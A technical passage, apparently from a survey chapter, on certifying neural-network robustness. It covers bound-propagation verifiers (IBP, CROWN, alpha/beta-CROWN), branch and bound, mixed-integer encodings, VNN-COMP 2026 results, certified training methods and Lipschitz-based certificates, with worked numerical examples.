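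Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its bounds are often too loose to be useful for a normally trained network, and it is used mainly in certified training.

### CROWN

CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on the input by using straight lines instead of intervals. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, place every activation function between two lines. A ReLU needs this only if it is undecided, meaning that the range of its input y includes both negative and positive values. If y runs from l to u, with l < 0 < u, then

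αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small.

The method then works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if it is negative. Once the method has passed back through the first layer, only a linear function of the input is left. The minimum of this function over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector replaces the sum of absolute values.

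With ε = 0.4, the inputs to both ReLUs in the small network range from −0.3 to 1.3. The upper line has slope 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125, and the lower line has slope 1. This gives

m ≥ 1 − 0.8125(x1 + x2 + 0.3) + (x1 − x2) ≈ 0.756 + 0.1875x1 − 1.8125x2.

Most of the x1 term has now cancelled in this lower bound. The bound is 0.85 at the centre, and the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 2, so the margin is at least 0.85 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.05. CROWN therefore certifies ε = 0.4, where IBP gives a lower bound of −0.3. For ε from 0.25 to 0.5, the CROWN bound is 1.25 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε = 5/12, or about 0.417.

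Fast-Lin, an older method, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. With CROWN, Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and bounding a network of more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. But no fixed rule for the slope is best everywhere. On the small network, Fast-Lin does better than CROWN because its lower slope of 0.8125 makes x1 cancel completely, which raises the bound at ε = 0.4 to 0.106.

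### Optimised slopes in α-CROWN

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the slopes that give the best bound and stop the search at any time. α-CROWN searches by gradient ascent. It also adjusts the slopes used to bound the hidden layers, according to its developers' summary, reprinted in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

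In the small network, the best lower slope for h2 equals the upper slope for h1, since only then does x1 disappear. The bound becomes

m ≥ 0.75 + 1/(16ε) − 2ε,

which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.445. The table compares the lower bounds on the margin:

| ε | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.20 |
| 0.43 | −0.36 | −0.04 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
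| 0.48 | −0.46 | −0.19 | −0.080 | 0.04 |

CROWN and α-CROWN are exact at 0.20 because both ReLUs are on throughout that ball and need no approximation.

### The limit of treating one neuron at a time

At ε = 0.48 the network is robust, but no choice of slopes proves it. For an undecided ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A verifier could replace each ReLU with its triangle and use linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the exact smallest margin under this relaxation. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, from the same input ranges, can give a tighter bound. On the small network this linear program gives the same bound as α-CROWN, so 0.445 is the limit for all such methods.

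The triangles allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce. At ε = 0.4, the linear program finds its smallest margin at x = (0.4, 0.4). The real network has h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0 there, but the first unit's triangle allows h1 up to 0.894.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) measured how much this limit matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks by solving the linear programs exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The best possible bounds of this kind closed little of the gap between the existing certificates and the errors that PGD found, so better slopes alone could not close it.

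One way past the limit is to add constraints that involve several neurons at once. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but some of the impossible combinations violate. In the small network, such an inequality is

h1 − h2 ≤ x2 + ε.

This inequality holds throughout the ball because h1 − h2 is at most 2x2 when x2 is positive and at most 0 otherwise. The impossible point above violates it, since 0.894 is greater than 0.4 + 0.4. Adding it to the linear program gives m ≥ 1 − x2 − ε ≥ 1 − 2ε, which is exact. Large networks have far too many possible inequalities to try them all, so the difficulty is finding useful ones. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with branching, uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives its inequalities from cases the search has already settled.

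### Branch and bound

The other way past the limit is to remove the uncertainty about a ReLU by considering both possibilities. Splitting the small network's ball on the sign of x1 + x2 gives two cases:

- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly. Since h2 is never below x1 − x2, the margin is at least 1 − (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 1 − 2x2, which is at least 1 − 2ε.
- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0, and the margin is 1 + h2, which is at least 1.

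Both bounds are positive for every ε below 0.5, so one split recovers the exact radius. The second ReLU can stay undecided.

Branch and bound repeats this on larger networks. It computes a bound for each case, discards the cases with a positive bound and splits the others again. Discarding every case completes the proof. When a case has no undecided ReLUs, the network is linear on it, so the verifier can either prove the case or find an actual error. This makes the method complete. The number of cases can double with each round of splitting, but a good bound often proves a case long before all its ReLUs are decided.

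Results depend on which ReLU the verifier splits. If it splits on x1 − x2 instead, h2 is exact in the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, but h1 is still undecided. Ordinary CROWN again gives 1.25 − 3ε for this case because it minimises over the whole ball, not just the part where x1 − x2 ≥ 0.

β-CROWN brings that condition into the bound. Since x1 − x2 is not negative in this case, subtracting β(x1 − x2) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, which therefore remains a valid lower bound on the margin. At ε = 0.43, choosing β ≈ 0.21 makes x1 cancel and raises the bound from −0.04 to 0.035. The program finds β by gradient ascent, as it does α, so it needs no separate linear-programming solver and can process many cases at once on a graphics processor. Even the best β leaves this case stuck at 0.445, though, and a larger radius would require a second split.

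The α,β-CROWN team describes a further improvement, Clip-and-Verify, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It cuts away the parts of a case already proved safe and tightens the ranges in the rest. The team says this more than halved both problem size and running time when verifying the stability of neural-network controllers.

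For networks with few inputs, many verifiers split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, combined input splitting with only IBP. On small, five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it proved 85 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved.

### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

A network can also be written as a set of constraints for a general-purpose solver. The usual mixed-integer encoding gives each undecided ReLU a switch z, which must be 0 or 1:

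h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ uz, and h ≤ y − l(1 − z).

These constraints force h = y when z = 1 and h = 0 when z = 0. The solver then minimises the margin over the inputs and switches together. If the switches could take fractional values, the constraints would describe exactly the triangle from the single-neuron relaxation. Requiring z to be a whole number therefore makes the answer exact, but it also makes the problem hard.

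Gowal and colleagues used this encoding to check their networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time and a linear relaxation also failed to certify the image, they counted it as an error. The resulting certified accuracy is a valid lower bound on robust accuracy, but a slow solver reduces it. In one of their MNIST examples, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that changed how the network classified an "eight", but exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a "two".

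Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case-splitting with arithmetic. Reluplex is an SMT solver whose creators proved the verification problem NP-complete. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Reluplex could take several hours to find the robustness radius for one input to a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. NeuralSAT, a current tool, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of ReLU states failed so that the search can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

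### VNN-COMP 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. In July 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on the regular track's 3,373 problems, which were grouped into 24 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Many properties concern robustness to small perturbations, but others concern controllers or power grids. All the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams chose the settings.

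A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points. On each benchmark, the best tool gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so the maximum in the regular track was 2,400. An extended track covered six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include.

| Tool | Score | Reported proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
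|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
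| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems and also won the extended track, with 600.0 points to Vibecheck's 574.0. Its team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, some of them chosen to exclude problems that plain CROWN can solve. Even so, no other tool except Vibecheck came close across the full set.

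Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple's developer deliberately limited it to PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 54 properties of the collision-avoidance networks, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN, and 161 properties of two small sentence classifiers, compared with 418. For malware classifiers, though, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

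Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it from a person's instructions. It combines many of the techniques above, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they say may be new. Bak had years of experience with an earlier verifier, nnenum, but it is still remarkable that an AI-written program came within 3% of the winner's score with no incorrect results on record.

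Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs. The 2026 competition required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software.

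A tool still got full points for a counterexample whose recomputed output missed its constraint by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. Suppose the small network had to be robust at ε = 0.49999. The property is true, since the smallest margin is 0.00002, but a tool that reported (0.49999, 0.49999) as an error would also get 10 points. Two tools can therefore both score with contradictory answers, though only in such borderline cases. Rounding can also undermine the proofs, as a later section explains.

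The error counts in the last column of the table combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples. A late bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples caused some of its 955 errors. NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 errors on the sentence classifiers and the other eight on SoundnessBench, and it scored zero on both benchmarks. Without the penalties, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result was also on SoundnessBench, which its own team had designed. This benchmark contains planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck only 53, but the single error gave Vibecheck the higher score.

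A tool can have few incorrect results and still be unsound, because the organisers generally do not know the right answer and can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for the largest and smallest outputs of a network and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found are safe. This amounts to counting a failed attack as a proof, and its developer acknowledges that it is unsound. Yet SobolBox had only two incorrect results and got full marks on two benchmarks.

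There is similar reason for caution about ACT's result on a benchmark of small vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, so its result here could reflect a real advance or a bug. The organisers gave it a score of 100, which reduced every other tool's share and accounts for most of the points α,β-CROWN lost.

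A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It relies on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them gives an obvious contradiction. In the small network at ε = 0.4, an error with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 would have to satisfy

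1 − x1 − x2 + h2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 − h2 ≤ 0, and x2 − 0.4 ≤ 0.

Adding the first two inequalities and twice the third gives 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false. The checker needs only the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, regardless of how the verifier found them. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require such proofs from every tool in the competition.

### Network sizes within reach

Verification has become much faster on the standard small problems. When researchers first tested the collision-avoidance networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

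For larger networks, the results of α,β-CROWN in 2026 give a rough picture:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

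The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only one pixel may change, so a proof for this network does not mean that a verifier could certify it on ordinary norm balls. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers multiply and normalise values, and these operations are harder to bound than a ReLU.

Even the same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how the network computes it. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they have more undecided ReLUs but give the same outputs. For example, a unit that is always on just passes along its input y, and one could replace it with

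c + ReLU(y − c) − ReLU(c − y),

which also equals y. If c lies inside the range of y, both new ReLUs are undecided. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties in this benchmark, which includes some of the original networks, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

According to Li and colleagues, the computation for IBP grows with the square of the layer width and for CROWN with the cube, while complete methods can take time exponential in the total number of neurons. Training also matters, because a network trained in the ordinary way usually gives either a useless bound or a very long search. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, add that despite recent progress, difficult properties often still can't be verified with a reasonable amount of computation.

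This is true even of networks trained to be easy to verify. For another 2026 benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such convolutional networks, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time. A wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 had the most timeouts, with 1,433 checks that would take more than 16 days in total if run one after another.

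Those timeouts leave it unclear whether the wide network is more robust than a narrower version. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy (66.04% versus 60.28%), but the wide one would have the higher robust accuracy (74.61% versus 72.62%) if every undecided image turned out to be robust for both networks.

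## Certified training

A network can withstand strong attacks and still be practically impossible to certify. Gowal and colleagues used PGD to train an MNIST network that withstood a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 0.1 on 98.7% of the test digits. An exact solver, given ten minutes per digit, could not prove any useful level of robustness for this network. A second network, which they trained on interval bounds, withstood the same attack on 97.9% of the digits, and the solver proved it robust on 97.8%.

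Robustness is easier to prove for one of the two networks because of its weights. Interval bounds widen with the absolute values of the weights, and exact solvers slow down as the number of undecided ReLUs grows. PGD training does not directly penalise either. Certified training includes the bound itself in the loss, so the network learns weights that give a good bound. A milder approach, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to Xiao and colleagues, adds only a penalty for undecided ReLUs and leaves the proof to a mixed-integer solver. It certified 95.6% of the digits at the same radius.

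### Training on the IBP bound

Adversarial training minimises the loss at a point found by an attack, and the true worst case may be higher. IBP training minimises a number that cannot be lower than the true worst case:

1. Pass the whole norm ball through the network with IBP, which gives a lower bound on the margin against each wrong class.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss with these lower bounds in place of the margins.
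3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The bounds consist of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, so the usual gradient calculation works on them too.
4. Move the weights slightly against the gradient.

If the IBP loss for an image is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, every lower bound is positive and the network is provably robust on that image.

For the small network at (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.3, the true smallest margin in the ball is 0.4, which gives a loss of log(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.513. IBP bounds both sums between −0.1 and 1.1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1.1, and the margin is at least 1 − 1.1 + 0 = −0.1. This gives an IBP loss of log(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.744. Because the lower bound on the margin is negative, IBP cannot prove that the network is robust at this radius, even though it is.

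Now suppose training may change the last layer, so that the margin is b − u·h1 + v·h2, with b, u and v all starting at 1. The IBP bound is b − 1.1u. One update on the IBP loss with a learning rate of 0.1 gives b ≈ 1.052 and u ≈ 0.942 and leaves v unchanged. This raises the bound from −0.1 to 0.016, so IBP can certify ε = 0.3. An update on the PGD loss would raise the bound only to −0.025. Both updates also enlarge the true radius, from 0.5 to about 0.56 with the IBP loss and 0.54 with the PGD loss.

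On a real network, training on the full IBP loss from the start tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues therefore used a mixture,

κ · (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss at radius ε),

and changed both settings during training. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, while ε starts at 0 and rises slowly to its final value. At ε = 0 the two losses are equal, so the network first learns to classify and then gradually learns to be provable. The final ε can be larger than the radius used in testing, which often improves the result.

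IBP bounds become accurate on networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and the mixed-integer solver raised this only to 32.04%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the figures were 91.79% and 91.95%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the solver raised certified accuracy from 44.12% to 50.02%.

The method is also fast. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training set took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for PGD training and two minutes for a certified method with a tighter relaxation. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The network reached only 6.1% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 and 16.0% clean accuracy, compared with 51.2% clean accuracy for ordinary training.

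### Keeping the bounds from exploding

Increasing ε slowly made training long. One run of CROWN-IBP (a variant described below) on CIFAR-10 took 2,000 epochs, including 900 spent raising ε. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found two reasons why so many epochs were necessary.

One is that the bounds are enormous in an untrained network. When a layer has n inputs and random weights, each interval going in contributes its width times the absolute value of a weight, and ReLUs halve the widths on average. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by a factor of

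(n/2) · (average absolute weight).

Xavier initialisation, a standard way of choosing the starting weights, keeps ordinary signals stable, but a layer with n inputs then widens the intervals by a factor of √n/4, which is about 45 for 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

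The other problem is that IBP training switches off too many units. A ReLU that is off throughout the ball outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by switching units off, but a network with too many units off has little capacity left for classification. Batch normalisation helps because it shifts the centres of the intervals towards zero before applying a learned adjustment. Shi and colleagues added it to every layer and also used two penalties that apply only while ε is rising. One penalises intervals that become much wider than those at the input, and the other penalises an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off.

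They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, training for 160 epochs. Average certified accuracy was 30.6% without batch normalisation and 33.0% with it in every layer. Adding only the new initialisation lowered this slightly to 32.4%, but adding both penalties as well raised it to 34.4%. Batch normalisation thus accounts for more than half the gain, and the initialisation helps only with the penalties. The best run reached 35.0% after about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The earlier 2,000-epoch run reached 33.4% with roughly twenty times the computation.

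### The paradox of tighter bounds

IBP gives the loosest bounds of any common method, so a tighter method should make a better training loss. CROWN-IBP limits the added computation by using IBP to find the ranges of the hidden units and CROWN only to bound the final margin. In the small network at ε = 0.3, this gives a bound of 0.35, much closer to the true value of 0.4 than IBP's −0.1. The usual version of CROWN-IBP uses the tighter bound early in training and shifts to plain IBP as ε rises.

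Training on the tighter bound throughout, without that shift, gives worse results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness separately, by applying each bound to an ordinarily trained network and taking the area under the resulting curve of certified accuracy against radius, where a larger area means a tighter bound.

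| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The worse results from training with tighter bounds must come from optimization, since the bounds themselves certify at least as much. hBox, for example, keeps an exact linear expression for every ReLU that is always on or always off, and uses intervals only for the undecided ones. It certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. If training found the best possible weights, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP, since it could use IBP's best weights. It does worse in practice, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it follows the tighter bound.

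Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes, the first of which is discontinuity. At ε = 0.25, both sums in the small network lie between 0 and 1, so both ReLUs are always on and hBox gives the exact bound of 0.5. If the constants in the first layer fall slightly, both ReLUs become undecided and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient before the drop does not reflect it. The IBP bound is about 0 both before and after the change, which is looser but keeps the training loss continuous. CROWN's bound also jumps, because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1.

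The other cause is sensitivity, meaning that the loss is strongly nonlinear in the weights. Fast-Lin's loss has no jumps, but the slopes of its lines depend on the range of each unit, which depends on the weights in all earlier layers. A small change in an early weight can therefore alter the bound in complicated ways, and the gradient describes the loss well only over short distances.

IBP is the only one of the five bounds that avoids both problems, and it trains the best network. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the methods also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the unfavourable properties by modifying the relaxations, but fixing one often made another worse, so it is hard to tell how much each property harms training.

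### How IBP training makes its own bounds tight

Tighter bounds train badly because they are harder to optimise, but this does not explain why a bound as loose as IBP's trains well. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied how IBP training changes the weights. They define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest interval that contains an output's true values, divided by the width of the interval IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact.

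While both ReLUs in the small network are on, the margin is 1 − 2x2. Its true range has half-width 2ε and IBP's has half-width 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5. All of the lost precision comes from x1, because its effects through h1 and h2 cancel in the true margin, but IBP bounds h1 and h2 separately and misses the cancellation. Increasing x2 lowers the margin through both h1 and h2, so IBP loses no precision for x2.

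Mao and colleagues prove that for two-layer linear networks, which have no ReLUs, IBP is exact if and only if, for every input and output, raising the input moves the output in the same direction along every path between them. If the combined weight matrix is d × d and none of the weights are zero, this condition lets only 2d − 1 of its d² signs be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

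This restriction can make a network less robust without improving its certificate. In the small network, setting v = 0 removes h2 from the margin, so no effects cancel and the IBP bound is exact. But the true radius at (0.5, 0) falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the radius that IBP certifies stays at 0.25. Training therefore has to balance tightening the bound against keeping the network robust.

For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues show that the tightness of IBP bounds at the start of training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and that IBP training increases it. They found the same pattern in experiments with ReLU networks, where IBP training made the bounds almost exact. Training without IBP barely changed their tightness and gave higher clean accuracy but less robustness. These results help to resolve the paradox, because they show that a bound that is loose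 on ordinary networks can be very tight on networks trained with it.

Pure IBP training made the bounds almost exact, but methods that raised tightness less produced better networks. Increasing width also improved certified accuracy, but increasing depth did not.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

The best recent methods use an attack to reduce how strongly IBP constrains the network. An attack loss is at or below the true worst-case loss, and an IBP loss is at or above it, so a mixture can come closer than either. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 do this in different ways:

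- SABR runs PGD to find a harmful point, then applies IBP to a small box around that point instead of the whole norm ball. A setting τ controls the size of the box.
- TAPS uses IBP for the first layers of the network, which gives a range for every unit there, and then runs PGD on the remaining layers within those ranges.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average, α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss). It resembles the loss of Gowal and colleagues, with the attacked image in place of the unaltered one.

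Here are the losses for the small network at (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.3. PGD finds the true worst case at (0.5, 0.3). SABR's box is a tenth as wide as the ball and is centred at (0.5, 0.27) so that it stays inside the ball.

| Training loss | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (the true worst case here) | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.4 and −0.1 | 0.536 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.538 |
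| IBP | −0.1 | 0.744 |

TAPS would give the same loss as IBP here because the network has only one hidden layer. Once IBP has fixed the ranges of h1 and h2, the attack can set h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 0, although no real input produces both values together.

A mixed loss is unsound, meaning it may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value on an image does not prove that the network is robust on that image. This does not weaken the final certificate, because a sound verifier checks the network after training without using the training loss. If the training loss underestimated the worst case, the verifier certifies fewer images, but its certificates are still valid.

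The verifier can also use much tighter bounds than those used in training. At ε = 0.3, CROWN can certify the small network but IBP cannot. The same happens on a large scale. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues list published certified accuracies of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification, so exhaustive search after training adds nearly 12 points. At 8/255, it adds less than one point, from 34.64% to 35.44%.

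Newer methods such as CC-DIST and AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, keep the IBP loss and add guidance from an adversarially trained teacher network. A later section covers them in more detail.

### What careful tuning changed

Every method above has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Researchers usually tuned these by hand and published a single result, so it was hard to know whether a new method was better or had just been tuned more. The CTBENCH benchmark put the methods in one code library and searched systematically for good settings, with up to 250 trials. Many methods then certified more images than their original papers had reported. But CTBENCH chose one balance between clean and certified accuracy for each method, often lowering clean accuracy.

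In 2026 Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A Pareto front is the set of results for which no other result is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark, using incomplete bounds that need little compute during the search and α,β-CROWN for the final results. Each cell below gives clean and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column shows the result they chose for comparison with CTBENCH, and the earlier IBP results come from Shi and colleagues.

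| ε | Method | Earlier paper | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
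| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

The older methods had been undertuned. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result. Part of this gain came from restoring the gradual transition from the clean loss to the IBP loss, which later researchers had dropped. Restoring it also helped IBP. SABR and MTL-IBP still clearly lead at this radius. SABR generally gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, though by a small margin.

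Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved since 2018. The IBP network from that year reached 32.04%, the improved IBP training of 2021 reached about 35%, and every later result in the table is between 32% and 36%. All four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points when they repeated training with different random seeds. These figures are for ordinary ReLU networks; SortNet, covered in the next section, uses a different kind of unit.

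The stall does not extend to TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255. Certified accuracy there rose from about 18% with IBP training in 2021 to 30.67% with MTL-IBP in the new evaluation, and clean accuracy rose from about 26% to 39.75%.

All these scores are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images that they use for the final score. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their results comparable, and then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new Pareto fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, though some of the drop may come from having fewer images left for training.

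Verification takes much of the computation in such comparisons. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and identified nearly the same best settings. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify rather than raise their scores by allowing longer searches.

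Kaulen also used MTL-IBP to train the six networks of the "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark, whose verification timeouts came up in the previous section. For the standard seven-layer convolutional network, Ladner and colleagues give these results:

| Test set and ε | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 658 (6.58%) |
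| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 134 (1.34%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 236 (2.36%) |

At 2/255, this network has higher clean and certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP result in the previous table. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is three points higher, but its certified accuracy is practically the same. Even if the verifier proved every timed-out image robust, certified accuracy at 8/255 would rise only to 36.83%, so a larger gain would require a different network.

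## Certificates from Lipschitz constants

Researchers can design a network whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, instead of computing bounds for a finished network. That rate and the margin at an input then give a certified radius without a verifier or a search.

### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the margin m, the largest factor by which m can magnify a distance between inputs. For any perturbation δ,

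m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖,

so the prediction stays correct as long as ‖δ‖ is below m(x)/L. Unlike CLEVER's estimate, a certificate needs a proved upper bound on L. If the bound is too high, the radius is smaller than it could be but still valid.

The usual bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Under the ℓ2 norm, a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so it contributes a factor of 1.

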